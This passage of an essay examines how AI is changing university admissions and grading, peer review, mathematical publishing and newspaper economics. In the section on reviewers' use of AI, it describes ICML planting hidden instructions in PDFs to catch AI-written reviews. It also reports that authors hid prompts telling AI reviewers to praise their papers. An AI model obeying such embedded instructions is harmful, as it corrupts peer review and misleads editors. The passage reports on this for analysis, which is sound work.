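Besides grades, a degree shows that a university selected the student. If a university admits one applicant in ten, an employer can learn something about its students from their admission alone. In England and China, admission rests mainly on supervised national exams, which AI hardly affects. American colleges rely more on school grades and personal essays, and AI has made both easier to produce. Several of the most selective, including Harvard and Yale, brought back compulsory admission tests in 2024, though their stated reasons had little to do with AI.

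Employers could hire people at 18 on the strength of an admission letter, but they rarely do, so a degree must offer them more than selection. Three or four years of study also add knowledge and some proof that a person can keep going at hard and sometimes dull work. AI weakens that proof as well, by reducing the effort a degree takes.

Students also pay for time, structure and one another's company. Few people will study statistics for a term without deadlines and someone who notices when they stop, as the low completion rates of free online courses suggest. For many students, the friends and future colleagues they meet matter as much as the teaching. In the autumn of 2020, Harvard taught online, with most of its students away from campus, and charged full tuition for the same degree. More than a fifth of its new students put off starting. They evidently thought the degree and the lectures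 alone weren't worth the price, at least when they could wait a year for the rest.

Selective universities could probably survive for a long time on the value of being admitted and the connections students make, even if their grades meant very little. At Harvard, the share of A grades rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025, and the university still turns away the great majority of applicants. At less selective universities, employers can tell little about a student from admission alone, and students are less likely to meet well-connected classmates. These universities therefore depend more on grades to show employers what their graduates can do, and their good students stand to lose the most if grades become unreliable, especially where the university is little known.

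If employers stop trusting grades, they or a professional body can do the testing themselves. In 2021 a single national exam, the Solicitors Qualifying Exam, began to replace the tests that English law schools had given to future solicitors. This happened before ChatGPT, and the regulator said its aim was to hold everyone to a consistent standard. English universities have lost part of their certifying role, but they still teach law to many thousands of students, and their teaching may be no worse. American law schools have likewise operated alongside state bar exams for generations.

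An outside exam makes it easier to imagine an alternative to university. Someone could prepare for it with an AI tutor, at a tiny fraction of the price of a law degree, and prove that they know as much as a graduate. But would-be solicitors still need a degree or an equivalent qualification as well as the exam. As long as professions and employers keep asking for both, universities can lose much of their authority to certify what people know and still attract students.

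## What happens to research when papers are cheap to write?

Universities rely on peer review to certify research. A scientist sends a paper to a journal, and an editor asks two or three experts, usually unpaid, to read it and advise whether to publish it. In computer science, large annual conferences do the same job. Peer review has long been unreliable. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the biggest machine-learning conferences, sent 882 papers to two separate committees, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

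Peer review is still useful because it saves experts' time. Suppose 200 people would each spend an hour on a paper before noticing that its data don't support its conclusion. If three reviewers spend four hours each and stop it, they save a net 188 hours. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) argues that the core institutions of science now all serve to manage scarce expert attention.

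Reviewers are mostly authors themselves, so when the same researchers write more papers, the reviewing work grows but the number of reviewers doesn't. Suppose 1,000 researchers write 1,000 papers a year between them, and each submission needs three reviews. A rejected paper usually goes to another journal, where it needs three more reviews. If journals accept a quarter of submissions and authors keep trying, the average paper goes through four rounds, so each researcher has to write 12 reviews a year. If AI lets the same people write 1,500 papers, and journals respond by accepting only a fifth of submissions, each researcher has to write 22 or 23.

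### More papers from the same people

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and built a detector from the differences in word frequency between the originals and the rewrites. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the start of that author's AI use, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

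Authors who took up AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science and law). These figures exclude core AI research, which was growing fast anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole increase. Scientists with several nearly finished projects may have been more likely to turn to a chatbot. Posting many papers also gives the detector more chances to flag one as AI-written, so the estimated date of adoption tends to fall in a busy period. But the models available in mid-2024 were far weaker than today's, so the effect could well be larger now.

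Some of the extra papers are welcome, because writing in a second language had presumably been holding back good research. The increase was largest among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

The same study shows why editors now find it harder to screen papers. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions in 2024 to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. As with cover letters on Freelancer.com, good prose stopped being evidence of care. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university instead, which would hurt the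 newcomers whom AI has helped.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found much less change. They studied the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, about a thousand changed in frequency after 2022. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. Most other trends continued, including growth in vocabulary and in the use of technical terms. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but mostly because of standard passages about licences and authors' contributions.

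These two studies are compatible because Bekkerman and colleagues describe the typical paper, while the number of papers is straining peer review. Bekkerman and colleagues' measures also cannot show whether a paper's results are correct.

### Reviewers use AI too

The strain is clearest at machine-learning conferences. AAAI, a general AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025. It needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that its submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Much of this growth would have happened without AI writing tools, because the field has attracted much more money and many more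 students. Other disciplines may have more time to prepare.

Some overloaded reviewers have let AI write their reviews. The computer scientist Graham Neubig received reviews for ICLR 2026 that he found wordy and that asked for unusual analyses. According to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), he offered a reward to anyone who could scan all the conference's papers and reviews for AI text, and the detection company Pangram Labs examined all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews.

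*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that AI wrote 15,899 of the reviews entirely and played some part in more than half. ICLR let reviewers use AI to correct their grammar, but not to write the whole review. Pangram sells the AI detector it used, so it has an interest in a high figure. But it also ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 21%.

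Reviewers whose reviews contained more AI text gave higher scores. Emi infers that they were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. The correlation could also arise because lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI.

ICML, a third machine-learning conference, let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed it for limited purposes. It then hid instructions in every submitted PDF telling any AI that read the file to include two particular phrases, drawn from a list of 170,000, in its review. This caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule, which also penalized that reviewer's co-authors.

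The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. But the method catches only reviewers who paste a paper into a chatbot and copy out the answer, and it was public knowledge for most of the review period. Authors can also use it to influence reviews. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them.

### Caps, bans and AI reviewers

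Archives, funders and conferences have begun to limit what people may submit. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. This rule reduces the load on arXiv's moderators by shifting work to peer reviewers, who are already overloaded. A year later, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) covered a new arXiv cap on preprints.

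Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the world's medical research, has considered at most six applications a year from each lead scientist. One scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author. Such caps limit a few extremely prolific people, but a cap of six papers would hardly affect anyone in the example of 1,000 researchers.

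Another approach is to restrict the use of AI in writing. The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue a point of view, requires authors to write substantially all of the text themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing. NeurIPS (2026) says it made this rule because AI writing adds little to an argument and puts peer review at acute risk. But the rule can be enforced only as well as AI text can be detected, and most of the burden falls on honest authors.

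AAAI tried using an AI system to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system assessed each paper in five stages, which included checking the mathematics and judging the importance of the result. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own reviews. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. At four hours per review, giving each paper two human reviews would take one person about 92 working years.

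Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews were worse at separating minor issues from major ones and contained more technical mistakes. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have noticed.

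The respondents were volunteers, and authors preferred the AI more strongly than committee members did. Authors may have been annoyed with human reviewers, who gave scores when the AI did not. A cheap review that finds real errors is still worth having, but this one did not reduce anyone's workload because AAAI added it to the human reviews and replaced no reviewers. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

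Other trials are looking for better ways to combine human reviewers and AI. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour, so they could fix mistakes before review (ICML, 2026). In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, consenting reviewers work with a language model under different instructions, and senior committee members rate the reviews without knowing which instructions applied. Since reviewers already use AI, the most useful thing to learn is probably which instructions lead to the best reviews.

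### When a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is further along than other subjects because AI already does first-rate research there. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

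A human referee may need weeks to check one long proof. But about 45% of the papers came with a version that a computer can check, the Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a textbook writes them as 2m and 2n and adds them to get 2(m + n). In Lean, the author must also define "even" and point to the rule that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n), though the software can fill in many routine steps. A small core program then tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

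Mathematicians wanted software to check proofs long before AI could do research. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and a team then rewrote the whole proof in a form that software could check, and finished in 2014. AI can now write such versions, which removes most of the labour.

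A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. If somebody defines an even number as twice any fraction, then 3 is even, because it is twice 3/2, and Lean will accept a proof that every whole number is even. A person therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, but these may fill only two pages when the proof fills a hundred. Unless AI also formalises the remaining 400 or so OpenAI papers, somebody still has to read their arguments, which would take one specialist more than eight years at a week each.

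Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or interesting. It will accept a proof that 1,234,567 is odd. Referees judge both correctness and importance, and once correctness is easy to check, judging importance becomes most of their job. Such software is less useful in other subjects. A computer can re-run the analysis in a psychology paper, but the data file doesn't show whether the interviewers did what they said they did.

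### Understanding, credit and authorship

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

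Hardly anyone needed to know that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, mattered because it established much of a deep link between two distant parts of mathematics, and others have built on it since. Famous problems were good targets because solving them usually required new ideas. If a model finds a proof that nobody studies, mathematicians get the answer but no new ideas to build on.

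That is a good argument against treating a list of solved problems as progress, but a weaker one against AI proofs, which may also contain new ideas. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. Explaining somebody else's proof has never earned a young mathematician as much credit as finding one, so universities would have to change what they reward to get the rest of the work done.

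Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should be credited as a paper's author. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

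Readers use authorship to assign credit and blame, and none of the three conventions serves both purposes well. A company can correct its errors, as OpenAI did within a day, but its name does not show which people, if any, understand the proof. Listing Claude discloses where the argument came from, but a model cannot answer for a mistake. The human-only rule keeps somebody responsible, but people may end up putting their names to ideas that were not theirs.

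The companies' conduct is also in dispute. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio says OpenAI now takes full part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper.

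Universities have a more immediate problem, because they hire and promote people largely on their publications. If AI contributes to half of all papers, a long publication list shows less about what a person can do, just as a good essay shows less about a student. Departments could question candidates in person or read two papers closely instead of counting twenty, but both would take more of experts' time, which is already short.

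### If companies make the discoveries

After Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947, universities went on teaching physics and studying semiconductors. But Bell Labs hired its scientists from universities, and it could do only as much research as they had time for. A company whose AI model needs three hours per result can do far more of the research itself.

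Besides writing papers, universities would still have to choose questions and check answers. The problems that OpenAI gave its model came largely from mathematicians who thought them worth asking. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger describes a writer who tried to estimate how many people take GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and made several beginner's mistakes in survey methods. He noticed because the result was absurd. Catching a wrong but plausible result would probably have taken an expert, and universities train most of those experts.

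Long-running data may be the hardest to replace. The American National Election Studies have asked voters similar questions since 1948, and no model can ask the voters of 1952 new questions. Munger points out that few companies would pay for such a series for decades, and that governments can politicise or cancel one. He sees the ability to keep such work going as a strength of slow institutions.

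The opposing view is that AI can take over these jobs too. Lovén notes that AI systems already generate and rank new hypotheses, and design and interpret laboratory experiments. AAAI's participants thought AI reviews were better than human reviews at finding technical errors. AI tutors matched human experts in a one-hour session, so AI may soon explain proofs as well as people do. If AI can also check AI's work, universities need to train fewer people to check it. Munger concedes that social science may one day be fully automated, but he thinks this is not close and argues that people will need expertise to steer the transition.

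This view is most convincing for checking and explaining, where AI is already good and improving fast. It is less convincing for choosing questions, because which questions matter depends partly on what people want to know. A model might rank a rare disease in one valley far below a famous conjecture, and the people who live there would disagree. AI agents could interview voters for an election survey and clean the data at very little cost, but someone would still have to fund the survey and keep its questions the same for another fifty years, and voters would have to be willing to answer.

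## What happens to newspapers when readers get the news from AI?

Most newspapers use subscriptions and advertising to pay for reporting, such as sending someone to council meetings, so they need people to visit their sites. AI threatens that income because someone who gets an answer from a chatbot or a search page may never go there. It also changes the work of producing news, because language models can transcribe, translate and write. But a newspaper could halve the cost of producing an article and still go bankrupt because too few people come to read it.

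### The visit that doesn't happen

Since 2024 Google has put a short AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links on many result pages. Suppose 10,000 people search for why their council tax is going up, and a local newspaper gets all the clicks because it has the best article. If 15% of searches lead to a click, the paper gets 1,500 visits. At 2p of advertising per visit, it earns £30, and if one visitor in 300 takes out a £60 subscription, it earns another £300. If a summary cuts the clicks to 9% of searches, the paper gets 900 visits and earns £18 from advertising and £180 from subscriptions, though the article cost just as much to report.

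Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a result 15% of the time on pages without an AI summary. On pages with one, they clicked a link 9% of the time, with 8% going to ordinary results and 1% to links inside the summary.

The summaries probably didn't cause all of that gap. Google showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word but for only 8% of one- and two-word searches. Someone who types a newspaper's name wants its site and will click, while someone who asks when the clocks change may not have clicked even without a summary. Summaries appeared on only 18% of searches, so even if they caused the whole gap, they would have cut total clicks by about 7%.

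Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of news sites, found that visits from Google search fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports a later fall of 40% in a year. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* that this fall ran from July 2025 to July 2026 and was twice as steep as the year before. Falls of 20% and then 40% would leave publishers with less than half of their earlier search traffic. The 280 news executives in the Reuters Institute's survey had expected to lose 43% over three years.

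Summaries have spread since Pew's study, and Google has added AI Mode, which answers in a chat. But AI can't explain all the lost traffic. According to the Reuters Institute, the British publisher Reach told investors that visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell by 46% in half a year because Google was favouring video and posts by ordinary users. Publishers also have reasons to describe the damage at its worst. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, presumably for the worst-hit searches (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

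Total readership has held up better in some figures than in others. Chartbeat found that search fell from 21% to 12% of North American publishers' pageviews in a year while overall traffic held steady (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). In Similarweb's figures, American visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026 (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*), but that comparison exaggerates the fall because it starts in a presidential election month. The figures also differ because Chartbeat counts pageviews, while Similarweb counts visits. A loyal reader may open ten pages in one visit, while someone who arrives from a search often reads one and leaves, so a site can lose many visits and few pageviews.

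That is somewhat reassuring for a newspaper with loyal readers. But many of those readers first found it through a search, and if fewer new readers find it, it will probably have fewer subscribers in five years.

Hard news has suffered less than other content because Google mostly leaves it out of AI Overviews. On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, Google showed live results and links to publishers' top stories instead of AI Overviews. Clicks to news publishers rose eightfold, and the click-through rate rose from 2.6% to 6.3% (Goodwin, 2026, *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day*). The higher rate accounts for about a 2.4-fold increase in clicks, so publishers' links must also have appeared more than three times as often. People eager for results might have clicked more whatever the page layout.

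Publishers of weather, television guides and horoscopes have probably lost more. These pages are cheap to produce and help pay for political reporting, as classified advertising once did.

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Search Engine Land, citing Chartbeat's data, reports that over two years sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day lost 60% of their search traffic, while sites with more than 100,000 lost 22%.

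Chatbots send publishers very few readers, accounting for less than 1% of their pageviews according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). They are still a minor source of news, though. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across its markets use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call them their main source. Among these users, 42% say they always or often click through to the original story, but people are bad at reporting such habits, and Pew observed a click-through rate of 1% for Google's summaries.

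### Can publishers make AI companies pay?

Some AI companies pay for news. OpenAI has deals with the Guardian, Axios and the Scandinavian group Schibsted, and Amazon has deals with the New York Times, Condé Nast and Hearst. The terms are mostly secret, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the Times's revenue. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of executives expected substantial income from AI companies, 49% expected a minor amount and 20% expected none. Those who expected none mostly worked for local publishers, public broadcasters and publishers in small countries.

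How much publishers can demand from AI companies depends partly on whether the companies need permission to copy their articles. In the United States the companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, but AI cases have depended mainly on whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reviews the rulings so far. In June 2025 two California judges found fair use in lawsuits by authors whose books had been used to train language models. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to their sales, but said such copying would often be illegal. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its collection of pirated books was not, and the company settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.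 On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of its rival Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a legal search tool on them. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

The ROSS ruling helps newspapers only if judges decide that an AI answer competes with the article it draws on. A New York court may settle that question in the suit the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The case has been combined with those of other publishers and authors, and was still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance. Publishers' suits over Google's AI Overviews have stalled, Abu-Fadel reports, though Google has begun to test licences and payments.

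Even if newspapers win in court, chatbots could still report their news, because copyright protects the wording of an article and not the facts in it. A chatbot that reports in its own words that the mayor has resigned copies nothing the newspaper owns. In 1918 the US Supreme Court stopped a rival news agency from taking the Associated Press's fresh reports and selling them as its own, but later courts have left little of that protection.

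Publishers can also refuse access. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's software from collecting their pages, Abu-Fadel notes. A site that blocks it is less likely to appear in AI answers. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA imagines a publisher telling AI companies that it is in 80% of their answers and that they need it. That argument works for a large title but badly for one whose facts are available from ten other sites.

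### Which newsroom jobs AI does well

Executives surveyed by the Reuters Institute most often rated back-end automation, which includes transcription and help with copy-editing, as very important. Transcribing an hour-long interview by hand takes three or four hours, but software does it in minutes. Mistakes do little harm as long as the reporter checks quotations against the recording.

Searching through documents and recordings may be more valuable, because AI lets newsrooms take on searches that were impractical before. After the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, the New York Times transcribed thousands of podcasts and videos to trace how he argued and built his movement. The work took two weeks, while similar investigations had taken a year or more. The Norwegian local paper iTromsø built a tool that searches government archives for possible stories, and has published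 several scoops from it. Journalists read the passages the software finds before they publish anything, but they don't see the ones it misses.

Readers usually can't check a translated article against the original, so somebody in the newsroom must. The fullest evidence on how American papers use AI text comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram's AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8% of those in English. Machine-translating English articles made the detector less likely to flag them, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the gap. AI may be writing many of the Spanish articles, not just translating them.

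AI-written text appeared in 9.1% of the articles, and AI seemed to have written more than half of these entirely. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather had the most AI text of any topic. The chain Advance Publications used AI in 81% of its weather reports, while its local-news arm was suing the AI company Cohere for training on its articles. Two of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used to identify the AI text. A rival detector agreed with 78% of a sample of the AI labels. At that rate, about 7% of all articles would still contain AI text.

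Writing weather reports from official data is a sensible use of AI, and newspapers automated them long before language models. Undisclosed use and mistakes are more worrying. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use and found that only seven disclosed it. Articles with AI text were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as articles without it.

The Italian daily Il Foglio used AI openly. For a month from March 2025 it printed a four-page daily supplement written by AI, including the headlines, while its journalists only asked questions and read the answers. The editor, Claudio Cerasa, called the experiment a success, said that sales had risen, and kept a weekly AI section. The Guardian noted that the first edition was clear and grammatical, but that none of its news articles quoted anyone directly. A model that works from existing text can summarise a debate about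 pensions well, but it does not interview pensioners.

Many newsrooms let AI suggest headlines, which is safe enough because an editor can read six suggestions in a few seconds and reject them all. But the gains are small. Only 13% of the executives called the effect of their AI projects transformational, and 42% called it limited.

AI could help newsrooms most with checking, which is also where they have been most careless. FactGenie, a tool at the Reuters news agency, picks out the key facts in a press release, and a journalist compares them with the original before sending an alert. The tool has halved the average time for some alerts. The journalist has the source on the screen, so checking takes less time than writing.

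In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that a freelance writer had used AI to compile for a company that sells supplements to newspapers. Ten of the fifteen books did not exist, though they were attributed to real authors. A few minutes of searching would have shown this, but the writer, the supplier and the newspapers each seem to have assumed that someone else had checked.

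### Why publishers cut jobs

Publishers say AI has replaced few journalists so far. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 67% of executives said that AI efficiencies had led to no job cuts, 16% reported a few cuts and 9% reported some added jobs.

Publishers have blamed lost traffic for large job cuts, though they have good reason to blame Google before their own decisions. Business Insider laid off about 21% of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, said the company had to be able to endure "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". In the same message, she promised to go all in on AI. The Washington Post cut about a third of its staff in February 2026. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that search traffic had fallen by nearly half in three years, partly because of generative AI. But the Post had also been losing around $100 million a year, and more than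 200,000 subscribers had cancelled after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate in 2024.

Publishers also plan to change what the remaining journalists do. The share of executives who want more original investigations and reporting from the scene exceeds the share who want less by 91 percentage points. For general news, the share who want less is larger by 38 points, because executives expect chatbots to supply it. They may be right about demand, but young reporters have usually learned the job by covering general news.

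### How accurate are AI answers about the news?

The largest test so far of how AI assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In the spring of 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions. They assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

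The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading link, which affected 31% of the answers. Major errors of accuracy affected 20%. One assistant, for example, named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. People often misread the overall figure of nearly half as the share of answers that were false. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

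AI assistants were also improving quickly. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers about its own news in an earlier test, and its journalists found them in 37% in the larger study. Models have become much better since, so neither figure is a good guide to current models. The testers work for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, though they published their criteria.

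Newspapers make many mistakes too. The journalism scholar Scott Maier asked sources for local stories in 14 American newspapers to check the articles for accuracy, and in 2005 he reported that they found errors in 61% of them. Many of the errors were minor, and his standard was different, so the figures don't show whether newspapers or chatbots are more reliable. But a newspaper can print a correction for everyone who read the article, while a chatbot's wrong answer goes to one person, and the newspaper it misquotes may never find out.

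### Who pays for the first report?

Suppose a reporter spends six weeks reading contracts and persuading a frightened official to talk, and proves that a council paid a builder for work he never did. Her time costs £6,000. A rival can rewrite the story in ten minutes, and a language model can do it in seconds. The economists Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud studied everything that French news media put online in 2013, and found that other outlets reproduced a quarter of stories in under four minutes. Copying was already nearly free before AI, but a reader who wanted the details still had to visit a news site.

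AI answers about the news depend on somebody having done the reporting. Only 5% of the summaries in Pew's study linked to news sites, and the most common sources were Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit. But Wikipedia's articles on current events rely heavily on newspapers. When AI tools do cite journalists, they favour specialists who have covered one subject for years, according to *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR* (Pachal, 2026). AI agents can do some reporting themselves, by reading council papers or requesting records, but they are much less likely than a human reporter to win the trust of a frightened official.

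| Who pays | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | Titles with loyal readers | Most people never pay, and searches bring in fewer new readers |
| AI companies, through licences | Big titles and news agencies | Few buyers, who also compete for readers |
| Donors | Investigations and local non-profit newsrooms | Donors change their minds |
| Taxpayers | Routine coverage of councils and courts | Governments can cut the money or use it as a threat |
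| A reader's AI agent, per article | Single stories from papers the reader would never subscribe to | One purchase can answer many people |

Commercial publishers plan to rely mainly on subscriptions, and 76% of executives surveyed by the Reuters Institute count them among their most important sources of income. Subscriptions reward papers that are worth returning to, and AI makes that quality more important. But they also keep the news from people who don't pay, and in rich countries more than four in five adults don't pay for any online news.

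AI agents that buy articles for readers could make it easier to sell them one at a time. Publishers have tried this before, and the Dutch company Blendle gave up on it and turned to subscriptions. One obstacle is that deciding whether a story is worth 20p is more trouble for a reader than paying the 20p. An agent with a budget of £5 a month could decide without asking.

At 3p an article, though, the £6,000 investigation needs 200,000 purchases to cover its cost. If an AI company buys one copy and retells the facts to 200,000 people, the newspaper earns 3p. The price would have to rise with the number of answers that use the article, and copyright gives the paper little power to demand this. Readers' agents would also buy what readers ask about, and few readers would ask about a council's building contracts before the scandal broke.

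Donors and taxpayers pay for the reporting itself, so copying doesn't harm them. Nieman Lab reported in October 2025 that non-profit news was growing in the United States, especially local news. In Britain, the BBC uses licence fee money to pay for about 165 reporters at local news organisations, who cover councils and share their stories with every outlet in the scheme. Donations and public money can both disappear quickly. The American government froze more than $250 million of support for independent media abroad in early 2025, and some outlets closed. Later that year Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting at home.

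### A national paper and a local one

A strong national title such as the New York Times should pass all three tests of survival. It has more than 12 million subscribers, many of whom also pay for its games and recipes, so it has rebuilt the bundle that advertising used to support. It still does original reporting, and AI makes some of that cheaper. Readers' reliance is harder to judge. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since 2015, and the figure for the United States is 25%. But only 20% trust news from chatbots, and trust in individual titles has fallen much less than trust in news generally. National papers that lack such loyal readers, or that depend on search and advertising, are in more danger, as the cuts at the Post suggest.

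A local paper is more likely to fail each test. It has lost more of its search traffic, AI companies have less reason to buy its articles, and a town of 30,000 people may not have enough subscribers to pay three reporters. Northwestern University's Medill School counted more than 130 American newspaper closures in the year to late 2025, part of a decline that began long before AI. Papers that stay open can fill their pages with AI-written weather reports and rewritten press releases. They will look much the same to a casual reader, but they will have no reporter at council meetings.

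Local news probably has the best chance of surviving if a charity or public fund pays a few reporters directly and the newspaper becomes one of several places to read their work. A town might then keep its local news even if its newspaper closed.

A newspaper's name can also stay in use after the paper closes. The Ashland Daily Tidings, founded in Oregon in 1876, stopped publishing in 2023. In December 2024 Oregon Public Broadcasting reported that strangers had taken over its website and were running what appeared to be AI-rewritten stories under the names of real journalists, some of whom had never worked there. A resident who found the site could easily have thought the town still had a newspaper.

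## Does AI destroy what institutions depend on?

In a 2026 *UC Law Journal* article, Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They think that even where everyone uses AI as its makers intended, it will leave courts, universities and public offices in a state similar to that of the Ashland Daily Tidings, whose name strangers kept using after its reporters had gone.

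### The argument and its examples

They first describe what keeps an institution going. Experienced members pass on what they know by working with newcomers. Decisions follow known rules and someone is accountable for each one, so people can object and the rules can change. People also deal with one another often enough to share a purpose. This lets an institution adapt without losing its legitimacy.

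Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages what institutions depend on through its affordances, the uses that its design encourages. A chatbot's design encourages people to hand over their work. If the chatbot does the work well, staff get out of practice and newcomers never learn. If it makes mistakes, staff lose time fixing them or fail to notice them. When software decides which medical bills an insurer refuses, people who might have objected to the rule also can't see it.

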